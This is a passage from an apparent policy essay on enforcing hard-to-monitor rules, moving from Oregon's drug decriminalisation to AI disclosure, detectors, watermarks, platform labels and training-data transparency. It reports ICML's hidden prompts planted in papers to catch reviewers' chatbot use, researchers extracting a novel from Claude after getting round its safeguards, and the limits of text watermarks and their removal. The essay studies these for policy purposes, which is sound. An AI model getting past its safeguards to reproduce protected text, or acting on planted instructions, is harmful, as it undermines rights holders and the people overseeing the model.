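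Oregon tried something similar with much less success. Under Measure 110, which took effect in February 2021, a person caught with a small amount of a drug such as heroin received a 100-dollar ticket, and could cancel it by calling a hotline for a health assessment. A Portland police sergeant told OPB (2024) that his squad had written more than 700 tickets "and got absolutely nowhere with it". In Portland's county, 1,917 people received tickets and 16 completed the assessment, according to Rogue Valley Times' *Oregon’s drug decriminalization experiment ends this weekend*. Courts convicted 93 percent of those ticketed, nearly always because they hadn't turned up in court.

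According to court data reported by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, the whole state collected 78,143 dollars from 7,227 people, or about 11 dollars each. The police had found these violations and the courts had recorded convictions, so the failure lay in the last part of p, the chance of punishing a violation once proved. Oregon's experience is therefore a warning about unenforced fines rather than undetectable conduct.

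#### The dispute over Oregon's overdose deaths

Overdose deaths rose sharply after Measure 110, and researchers still disagree about why. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, estimated that the measure caused 181 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent.

But fentanyl, a very powerful opioid, was spreading through Oregon at the same time. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, measured its spread by the share of police drug samples that contained it. After accounting for that spread, they found no significant effect of decriminalisation on fatal overdoses over two years. Their estimates ranged from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more.

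Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, added another year of data and estimated about 1,186 additional deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023. They also questioned measuring fentanyl's spread by its share of the drug samples police send to laboratories. If 20 of 100 samples contain fentanyl, and police then make fewer arrests for other drugs so that the other 80 samples fall to 40, fentanyl's share rises from 20 to 33 percent even though there is no more of it on the streets. An analysis that adjusts for that share could mistake part of the law's effect for the effect of fentanyl.

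The objection is plausible but doesn't settle the question. In Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026), Hansen said the study's findings "do not end any debate", and that most of the rise in deaths came from fentanyl. These studies also count deaths rather than drug users. A more dangerous supply can kill more people even if the number of users stays the same, so we can't tell from this dispute how far the old penalty discouraged drug use.

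Oregon made possession a crime again in September 2024. There is little evidence that heavier penalties would have prevented the deaths. Colorado raised its penalties for possessing fentanyl in 2022, and *Implementation of a Statewide Fentanyl Possession Law and Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths* found no overall change in opioid deaths there.

#### Arrests and discretion after a change in the law

Decriminalisation has a clearer effect on arrests. Hall and colleagues found that drug arrests fell sharply in Oregon and in Washington, where a court had struck down the state's possession law. In British Columbia, a decriminalisation pilot cut police reports of possession by 39 percent, but overdose deaths fell no faster than in Ontario or Alberta, according to *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026). The province ended the pilot amid concerns about public drug use, although nobody had systematically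 counted how often it occurred.

Fewer arrests reduce the harm that selective enforcement can do, even if the police choose people as unevenly as before. If the yearly risk of arrest fell from 3.5 to 0.35 percent for Black users and from 1.2 to 0.12 percent for White users, Black users would still be about three times as likely to be arrested, but far fewer people would have a criminal record from an arrest.

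However, a new law doesn't necessarily change what officers do. *Impact of drug legislation on crime reduction*, a review of earlier studies, describes a 2009 reform in Tijuana, Mexico, that had no significant effect on possession arrests. Police there increased enforcement against drug users. Restoring criminal penalties can leave just as much discretion. Oregon now has deflection programmes, which offer treatment instead of prosecution, but a state audit summarised by Right Now Oregon (2025) found that counties used them inconsistently.

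### Private AI use and the choice of whom to investigate

A rule about private AI use would share several features with a ban on cannabis. Huge numbers of people could break it at home, and few would have a reason to complain. Officials would mostly catch the people who were easiest to see. If they relied on public archives, they would find journalists but miss consultants who send unlabelled AI reports to clients. If they relied on tips, people with rivals or political enemies would face the greatest risk. Enforcement would be uneven in both cases even if the rule, like possession laws, named no group.

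AI rules that cannot be monitored are less likely to cause the most serious harms of drug prohibition. For example, nobody needs a criminal gang to obtain an article that lacks an AI label. A ban on AI models that many people want could create an illegal trade, but the cause would be demand for the models as well as the difficulty of detecting them.

Unequal enforcement could also be harder to discover for an AI rule than for a cannabis law. Nguyen and Reuter could calculate each group's risk only because they knew how many people used cannabis and whom the police arrested. An AI regulator could publish whom it investigates and why, and pay for anonymous surveys of whether people follow the rule. Without that information, a newspaper that suspected officials of singling it out would struggle to show that its competitors had broken the rule just as often.

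Random selection would leave officials less room to choose. Officials who can't tell which of a thousand journalists used a chatbot would lose little by picking names at random, unlike the inspectors in Gujarat.

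## AI disclosure and labelling mandates

A law can make either the publisher or the company whose system generated the material responsible for telling readers that it is AI-generated. The AI Act does both. A journalist who publishes an AI-generated article must label it, and the provider of the chatbot she used must build a machine-readable mark into its output. The journalist decides whether to comply each time she publishes, whereas the company decides once, in its software. Outsiders can often test whether the chatbot's output carries the mark.

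### Disclosure rules at scientific journals

In 2023, scientific publishers began requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had an AI policy, which nearly always let authors use AI as long as they disclosed it. The share of text produced by AI, which He and Bu estimated from patterns in the wording, grew about equally fast at journals with and without a policy.

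Since most of the policies permit AI, equal growth doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. The disclosure figures are stronger evidence against the policies. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed help from AI with the writing, or 0.1 percent. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that contained a disclosure. About 70 percent of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in those journals, which is roughly what we would expect if the policies had no effect.

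The study may somewhat understate the rules' effect. A few journals ask for disclosure in a cover letter or an online form, which readers never see. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to influence the papers in the sample. These problems are very unlikely to explain a gap of 40 to 1.

The deterrence view predicts such a gap. An author who doesn't disclose runs almost no risk, so even a small drawback to disclosing is enough to stop her. Writing the statement takes a minute, but she may worry about what editors will think of it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reported this worry as a likely reason for the low rate. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it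 to a PhD student. The participants were laypeople, so editors might judge differently.

### Forms, checklists and copied statements

Authors at some computer science conferences disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosure statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and in 40 percent of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference.

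One explanation is that these conferences made disclosure routine. ICLR encouraged authors to put their statement in a separate section of the paper, and EMNLP let them use a checklist they already had to submit. A checklist reminds authors of the rule and gives them a place to answer. Most people also find it harder to conceal something when asked directly than to forget to mention it.

Medical journals have also asked authors directly about their use of AI, but with much less success. In April 2024 the publisher BMJ Group began to require authors to disclose and describe any use of AI when they submitted a manuscript. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7 percent of 25,114 manuscripts, while surveys had put researchers' use of AI at between 28 and 76 percent. If those surveys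 describe the same authors, between one in five and one in thirteen AI users disclosed it. That comparison is rough, because a researcher who uses AI in general may not have used it for a particular manuscript. An earlier summary of the study, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, adds that 87 percent of those who disclosed had used AI to improve their writing.

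| Papers | Where authors usually disclose | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journals studied by He and Bu, early 2025 | In the methods or acknowledgements | 0.4% |
| BMJ Group journals, 2024 | On submission, in answer to a question | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | In a checklist or in the text | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, all submissions | In a separate section | 64% |

Forms may explain much of the rise from 0.4 to 5.7 percent, but they can't explain most of the rise from 5.7 to 64 percent. Computer scientists are more open about AI than researchers in many other fields, and the two conferences took place later, when using AI had become more normal. If most colleagues admit that a chatbot polished their prose, nobody loses much by admitting it too. Defenders of lightly enforced rules have this kind of coordination in mind. Fear of rejection may also have played a part at ICLR.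 After complaints about machine-written submissions, ICLR announced that it would reject papers for undisclosed heavy use of AI.

The statements are also less informative than their number suggests. Among the ICLR papers with a statement, 96.5 percent reported AI use for editing the text and only 2.1 percent for generating synthetic data. The 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure was usually necessary for synthetic data and rarely necessary for editing. Perhaps few authors used AI for anything more serious than editing, but they could also be disclosing the uses least likely to count against them.

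Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It says that a language model helped with the writing but played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and that the authors take full responsibility. An AI-text detector classified the statement itself as machine-written. The statement may be true of some of the 95 papers, but a reader can't learn much about a paper from a paragraph that its authors copied from elsewhere. The 95 copies are under 1 percent of the 12,577 ICLR statements, so most of the doubt about these disclosures has to come from what they leave out.

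A legislature could easily get the same result with the journalist by requiring every newspaper's submission form to include a box for disclosing AI use. Many more writers would tick it, and some editors would add a standard line to every article to be safe. Compliance would appear high, but readers would stop noticing the line.

### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Journals and conferences rely on peer reviewers, researchers who read a submission and recommend whether to accept it. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to enforce a ban on reviewers using AI, and its method allows an unusually good test of a hard-to-monitor rule.

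The conference had two policies. One banned reviewers from using AI chatbots. The other let them use chatbots to understand a paper and to polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the strict policy only if they were willing to follow it when they reviewed. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the conference chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that everyone under the ban had either asked for it or said that they didn't mind.

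The organisers then hid a mark in each paper. Readers would not see it, but a chatbot that processed the file would tend to leave a recognisable trace in its answer. A program searched the reviews for these traces, and a person checked each one it found. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review by someone under the ban.

The conference organisers found and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had broken the ban. Of those reviewers, 398 had to review for the conference to have their own papers considered. The organisers rejected all 497 papers connected with these 398, about 2 percent of all submissions.

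#### How many violations the marks missed

The 795 reviews are a lower bound on violations, because the marks mainly caught reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file and copied its answer with few changes. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and the marks had no effect on some chatbots.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tried to find out how much AI use the marks had missed. In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector, which classified only about half of those written under the ban as fully human. The marks had flagged about 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews that the ban covered. The organisers therefore probably caught between 3 percent of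 violations (if half of those reviews broke the rule) and 7 percent (if 22.5 percent did).

The ban still changed behaviour. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had no preference to one policy or the other and tested 500 reviews from each group. Pangram found signs of AI in 64.6 percent of reviews under the permissive policy and 51.8 percent under the ban. The ban reduced AI use by about a fifth among people who had volunteered to obey either rule. We should expect a smaller reduction among people who object to the rule.

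#### Where the sanction got its force

The conference could punish these reviewers, even though it can't fine anyone, because it controlled whether their own papers were accepted. Suppose a chatbot saves a reviewer three hours and the chance of being caught is 5 percent. The penalty then deters the reviewer only if losing the paper is worse than 60 hours of extra work (3 / 0.05). The paper had only about a 27 percent chance of acceptance, so an acceptance has to be worth more than about 225 hours of work. It probably is worth that much to a PhD student who has spent months on a paper.

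The other 108 reviewers had no such papers at stake, and for most of them the only consequence was that the organisers deleted the offending reviews. For the same violation, one reviewer lost nothing while another lost a year's main publication, and so did co-authors who had done nothing wrong. The organisers searched every review under the ban and didn't choose whom to pursue, so this isn't selective enforcement in the usual sense. But the punishment depended on what the conference could take away, not on how serious the violation was.

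It is unclear how much of the effect came from fear. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62 percent mentioned the conference's policy, but many of them also gave other reasons. Fear alone should have had little effect on careful reviewers who knew about the marks, because they could expect to avoid them. The effect of an earlier ban without this kind of check seems to have worn off quickly. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, covers ten cancer journals that in late 2023 prohibited reviewers from using AI. The number of reviews with detectable AI text fell that quarter and then started rising again.

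The ICML case also gives critics of unenforceable rules some support. Three-quarters of the reviewers who used AI reported that it saved them time, so those who kept their promise not to use it worked longer for the same reward. Some survey respondents complained that such bans "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Kim and colleagues found that the ban had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted or on their scores, while the permissive policy produced reviews 5 to 7 percent longer. Authors who had asked for human reviewers might reply that they cared who read their work, regardless of the score.

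NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted hidden marks later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, noticed a mark, assumed that the submission's authors had planted it to cheat, and at first rejected the paper. Auer objected that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, said that researchers there had shown overwhelming support. Both may be right about their own colleagues. A larger problem is that the marks become less useful each time organisers use them. Several respondents to the ICML survey already considered them obsolete, and many suggested that conferences should provide an approved chatbot that records how reviewers use it. The fourth view proposes the same remedy,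 although reviewers could still use a different chatbot.

### How many honest writers a detector accuses

ICML could plant its marks in the papers because it distributed them. An authority enforcing the labelling rule against journalists would have only the finished article, so it would probably use a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

Suppose an authority tests 1,000 unlabelled articles, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 80 of those. If the detector also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 900, the authority accuses 9 honest writers, about a tenth of everyone it accuses. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent, the number of honest writers accused rises to 45, more than a third of the total accused.

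| Honest articles wrongly flagged | AI articles caught | Honest writers accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

The higher error rate barely weakens deterrence, since p − f falls only from 79 to 75 percent, but 36 more honest writers have to defend themselves. The share of accusations that are wrong also rises as the rule succeeds. If only 10 of the 1,000 articles came from AI, a detector with a 1 percent error rate would catch 8 of them and accuse about 10 honest writers.

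#### What current detectors can do

The best detectors now have much lower error rates than the two in this example. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, with no special training for the task, caught 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram's latest detector also caught 97 percent and flagged none of the human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also found a low false-positive rate, with Pangram flagging only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

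An inspector who runs the journalist's article through a good detector will very probably learn that a machine wrote it, even if reading it would not reveal this. The chance of finding a violation therefore no longer has to be low for text that comes straight from a chatbot.

Detecting AI-generated text doesn't prove a violation, because human review could exempt the article from the rule, and a detector can't tell whether anyone reviewed it. The journalist didn't read her article before she published it, but she could say that she had. Her editors' records, if there are any, would be better evidence than the article's wording.

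Detectors are also less accurate on text that a person wrote and AI then edited. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) took peer reviews written before modern chatbots existed and had AI polish some of them. Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, classified about 3 percent of the polished reviews as AI-generated. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had written their own reviews and used a chatbot only to correct the grammar, a detector with a 3 percent error rate would have wrongly flagged about 2,250 reviews.

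Errors were much more common in another test. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of scientific abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The difference from Saha's results may partly reflect what each study counted as a flag. Detectors often have a "mixed" category for text written by both a person and a machine, but Saha and colleagues counted only text labelled "AI". Officials would also have to decide whether to count "mixed" results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positives rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence results.

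A rule is easier to enforce if it covers only text that AI wrote from start to finish. A rule that permits AI polishing but forbids ghostwriting depends on the distinction that detectors are worst at making. A ban on all AI use avoids this problem, but everyone who corrects their grammar with a chatbot would violate it.

#### Who gets accused

AI detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one detector classified nearly 98 percent of English essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, while detectors rarely misclassified native speakers. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. Today's leading detectors have largely fixed this problem in English, but the free ones that a poorly funded office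 might use have not, and detectors are less reliable in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular free detectors on Kazakh and found that one wrongly flagged about a quarter of human passages and another 81 percent. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that people and detectors may also mistake autistic people's writing for AI output, though so far the evidence is anecdotal.

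Even an error-free detector would burden some groups more than others. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI text. A rule against undisclosed AI would therefore catch more people who write in a second language, much as patrols in certain neighbourhoods catch more Black cannabis users. Disclosure can hurt these writers too. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who admits to using AI for translation also reveals that she isn't a native speaker, which reviewers may hold against her.

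An innocent person also finds it hard to dispute an AI detector's verdict. A plagiarism checker shows the passage that someone supposedly copied, so anyone can compare the two texts, but a typical AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The author was innocent of misconduct, but nothing in the story itself could have proved it.

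ICLR dealt with this by using detectors only to decide which papers its organisers should look at. The organisers then rejected a paper only if they found concrete evidence, such as references to works that don't exist. An authority could treat the journalist's article the same way. That would protect honest writers but miss violators whose chatbots make no obvious mistakes, and the number of such violators grows every year.

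### The marking duty on AI companies

Article 50 avoids many of these problems by requiring companies to mark AI-generated content instead of relying on officials to guess. The mark must be as effective, reliable and hard to remove as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. Professional users who have to label a deepfake (a realistic but false image, recording or video) must do so by the time people first see or hear it.

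Systems already on the market when the marking duty began in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, so a count of fully compliant providers would have meant little before this month.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in early 2025. It found adequate machine-readable marks at 38 percent of them (19 systems) and adequate visible labels for deepfakes at 8 percent (4 systems). None of the 50 was breaking the law, since the duty had not begun. The figures provide a baseline for comparison because they show what companies did when marking depended on reputation and good intentions, which on this evidence persuaded a minority.

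Since then, at least the largest companies have acted. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content by August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Days after the duty began, Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text, and that users could not turn this off. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024, so that decision can't be attributed to the law. The law is a more likely cause of Anthropic's decision, given the timing.

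#### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several acceptable candidates. A watermark uses a secret key to bias or determine some of these choices in a way that readers without the key don't notice. If the key marks half of the candidates as favoured at each step, about 50 percent of the words in ordinary text will be favoured by chance. A 400-word passage with 60 percent favoured words is very unlikely to occur by chance, so someone with the key can conclude that the model probably wrote it.

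The journalist's article might therefore now carry a trace. But the mark is weaker in short passages and in text that leaves the model little choice, such as computer code. Nemecek and colleagues tested a public version of the method that Google and Anthropic use, and found that its detection of marked code was hardly better than guessing. The mark survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite. It also shows only that the model was involved. If the journalist wrote the article herself and asked Claude to tidy it, the article would still carry the mark.

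For now, outsiders can't check most of what the companies say about their watermarks, though Anthropic has promised a public detection tool. Nemecek and colleagues argue that neither the companies' assurances nor their users' suspicions can be tested until independent experts can examine how the companies manage their keys and how often their detectors err. Many users have been suspicious, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A program that supposedly removes the watermark gathered over ten thousand endorsements on a software-sharing site within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

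A law may be necessary because a company that marks its text while its rivals don't may lose customers to them. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, partly because people could remove it easily and because it might burden non-native speakers. If every provider has to mark its output, users have less to gain by switching, so each company loses fewer customers by complying as more of its rivals comply.

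#### Why the deterrence condition is easier to meet

Marking also fits the deterrence view. The software costs little compared with a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and an inspector can check compliance by opening an account, generating a hundred images and looking for the marks. This check is almost certain to catch a provider that marks nothing, and a few inspectors can test the main providers in a week. Text will be harder to check until the companies provide working detectors, which is a good reason for authorities to insist on them first.

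The marking duty leaves out some of the people who most want to deceive. It applies to systems, such as apps and websites, but not to the models behind them, so someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home can produce unlimited unmarked images. Free and open-source systems are covered, but an official would have to find the person offering one before enforcing the duty. A missing mark is therefore not evidence that a text or picture is genuine.

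### What platforms do with the marks

Most people never inspect a file for hidden marks, so they see a label only if a social media platform reads the mark and displays one. Labelling can fail at several points before then. Suppose generators mark 90 percent of AI images, 80 percent of those marks survive uploading, and the platform reads and displays 70 percent of the surviving marks. Viewers then see a label on about half of all AI images (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Even if the platform displayed every surviving mark, they would see a label on only 72 percent.

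Indicator, an online publication, tested how well platforms label AI content in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such material, but they correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best with AI images, labelling 55 percent of them. TikTok labelled only clips made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, even though they could have controlled every step from generation to labelling.

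Four of the five platforms had improved by Indicator's second audit, in March 2026. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding the industry's standard origin data to images from its own AI site, although it helps run the group that promotes the standard.

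These promises were voluntary, and the results give little support to the idea that public commitments are enough. Disapproval of the platforms was weak because users can't see which labels are missing. The first audit may have contributed to the improvement found in the second, or the laws about to take effect in the EU and California may have, but two audits aren't enough to tell which.

The audits do show that an outsider can easily check a platform. Indicator knew which posts were AI-generated because it had made them, so it needed no detector and risked no false positives. A regulator could repeat this every month with new files and publish the scores. But Article 50 binds the providers and professional users of AI systems, and a platform that only hosts what others upload is ordinarily neither. The EU therefore regulates how content is marked at the source, while whether platforms show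 those marks to users depends largely on other rules and on goodwill. Making platforms responsible would turn them into gatekeepers, which are usually tempted to be overcautious, in this case by labelling too much. A wrong label is less harmful than a blocked article, but it may still harm a photographer whose real picture is tagged as "AI".

### China's labelling rules

China has gone further and placed duties on almost everyone involved. Since 1 September 2025, AI generators have had to add a visible label and hidden data to what they produce before anyone publishes it. Platforms have to look for AI content and label anything they confirm or suspect is AI-generated, and users can declare it themselves. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes the requirements. For example, the label on an image has to measure at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side,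 and a video needs a label at the beginning and another at the end.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has enforced these rules on a scale no European authority could match. Before the Lunar New Year of 2026, it announced that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illegal AI content and acted against 13,000 accounts. In May, Yicai Global (2026) reported that since January the regulator had taken down over 520,000 short videos, penalised more than 68,000 accounts and issued 54 formal notices. In March the regulator had also ordered 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. The two sets of figures seem to cover different things, so we can't add them or compare them to find a trend.

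Unlabelled AI videos were nevertheless abundant on Chinese social media in early 2026, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk notes that users post roughly 34 million videos a day on TikTok alone. On a network of that size, half a million removals would be less than 2 percent of one day's uploads. Nobody knows how many unlabelled clips there were in China, so the chance of being caught posting one is also unknown, but it was apparently low enough for many people to take the risk.

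The platforms had reasons not to enforce labelling strictly. They compete for viewers, and none wants to be stricter than the others. ByteDance, which owns the largest Chinese video app, won attention for a new video generator partly because users could download its clips without a watermark. Foreign tools such as OpenAI's Sora add no data that Chinese platforms can rely on to identify AI video, and Sora clips were popular. A duty on gatekeepers works only if they expect to lose more by ignoring it than by annoying their users. Removing a user's video does the platform little harm. The orders to 12 platforms in March suggest that the regulator had reached the same conclusion.

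When unlabelled AI videos are everywhere, officials can remove almost any they dislike and cite a real violation, while sparing the ones that suit them. Critics of unenforceable rules could point to ChinaTalk's finding that unlabelled videos mocking foreign rivals tended to circulate without much trouble, while political dissent rarely appeared at all. The mocking videos included fake scenes of American soldiers arresting Venezuela's president and of overweight American factory workers. This pattern is consistent with selective enforcement, but it is one observer's impression rather than a count, and the regulator may have given priority to clips it considered dangerous.

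Outsiders could test this suspicion much as Indicator tested the American platforms. They would post unlabelled clips that differ only in who is shown favourably, and record which ones are removed. This might be dangerous for the people posting in China. In Europe, where national authorities have only just begun to enforce Article 50, a university could run the test and pay only for a few subscriptions.

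## Restrictions on training data

A university can test a platform's labels because it made the test pictures itself. A publisher that suspects a developer of training on its books can't see what the model was trained on, because the developer assembled the training text in private and the finished model contains no list of sources. The publisher can question the model, watch which bots visit its website, or try to obtain the developer's records.

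### What a model's answers can prove

The simplest way to test whether a model was trained on a book is to get it to recite the book. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported extracting about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, which leaves little doubt that Claude's training data contained the novel. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced only about 4 percent before it refused to continue, but that is hardly evidence that OpenAI left the novel out of its training data.

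Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that even determined attempts to extract memorised text don't recover all of it. Short matches can also wrongly suggest that a text was in the training data. Shen and colleagues describe research from 2025 in which language models stitched fragments together to complete, word for word, passages that had not appeared in their training data. Even when a model reproduces a whole book, the output doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected one that somebody else had posted online.

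Researchers have also developed membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training set from how predictable it is to the model. Text from the training set tends to be predictable, but so does clichéd text from outside it. In 2025, researchers led by Jamie Hayes tried one of the strongest tests on language models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the test would identify the training text less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test also requires training many similar models for comparison, which few publishers could afford.

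With error rates like these, accusations about single books are risky. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 books, 500 of which the developer used. If the test detects 20 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, it correctly flags 100 books and wrongly flags 190.

A publisher can combine weak evidence from many passages if it only wants to know whether the developer took its whole catalogue. Suppose it compares 1,000 passages from its books with 1,000 similar passages that the developer cannot have seen. If the model predicts the published passage better in 550 or more of the 1,000 pairs, the probability of that happening by chance is below 1 in 1,000, provided the pairs are independent. But the two sets must differ only in publication. If the unseen passages are newer, the result may only reflect their age.

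A publisher can avoid this problem by writing 1,000 random sentences, picking one by lot and hiding it in its online edition. A model that wasn't trained on that sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than the other 999. Like the hidden marks that caught reviewers at ICML, this works only for text that the publisher prepared in advance. The test also requires access to the probabilities the model assigns, which many commercial services don't provide, and a single sentence may have no measurable effect on the model. Shen and colleagues list planted marks among the methods that still need research.

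### The voluntary rule in robots.txt

Website owners can ask bots to keep away by placing a file called robots.txt on their site. They can use it to address particular bots, mark parts of the site as off limits or request a delay between page visits. The file doesn't block bots, so it works only if they read and obey it.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock et al., 2025) studied 130 bots that identified themselves while visiting 36 websites of one institution. On one busy site, the researchers replaced the usual robots.txt file with three stricter versions, each for two weeks. In the first they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, in the second they told most bots to keep to one part of the site, and in the third they told most bots to stay out altogether. Average compliance was 62 percent with the first version, 31 percent with the second and 26 percent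 with the third.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Use one part of the site | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Browsers run by software | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Part of the fall in compliance may come from how the study measured it. A bot that visits once a day meets the 30-second delay between pages whether or not it has read robots.txt. For the total ban, the study measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to open.

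AI data scrapers, which collect text for training, were an important exception to the average because they obeyed the total ban more often than the milder rules. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot obeyed it completely. Bytespider scored 3 percent, and its owner, ByteDance, had not promised to respect such files. But Apple's bot scored only 4 percent, even though Apple had made that promise.

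This fits the conditions under which a rule can work with little enforcement. A bot that gives its name leaves it in the site's records, where the owner can see it and complain. A developer that obeys also loses little data as long as few sites refuse. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 of 569 start-up websites blocked an AI training crawler, and 467 didn't mention AI crawlers at all. Start-ups want people to find them, however, and news publishers refuse much more often.

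A developer whose named bot obeys robots.txt can still get the text by using a collection that somebody else gathered, or by sending a bot that looks like an ordinary browser. Kim and colleagues also found signs that some bots use the names of other bots that websites are more willing to admit. The publisher's records can therefore show that GPTBot did not visit, but not that OpenAI never obtained the articles.

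EU copyright law lets publishers use a machine-readable notice to opt out of commercial text mining, so a refusal in robots.txt can have legal force. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice also promise to follow robots.txt, but neither the law nor the promise makes it easier to find copies that a company hides.

### Training-data summaries before and after enforcement began

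Developers must supply some of the missing information in the training-data summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders and others to exercise their rights. The duty took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines, so that year can be compared with the months that followed.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by 12 January 2026. Four came from small or open projects: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the official template but didn't mention the legal duty. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none.

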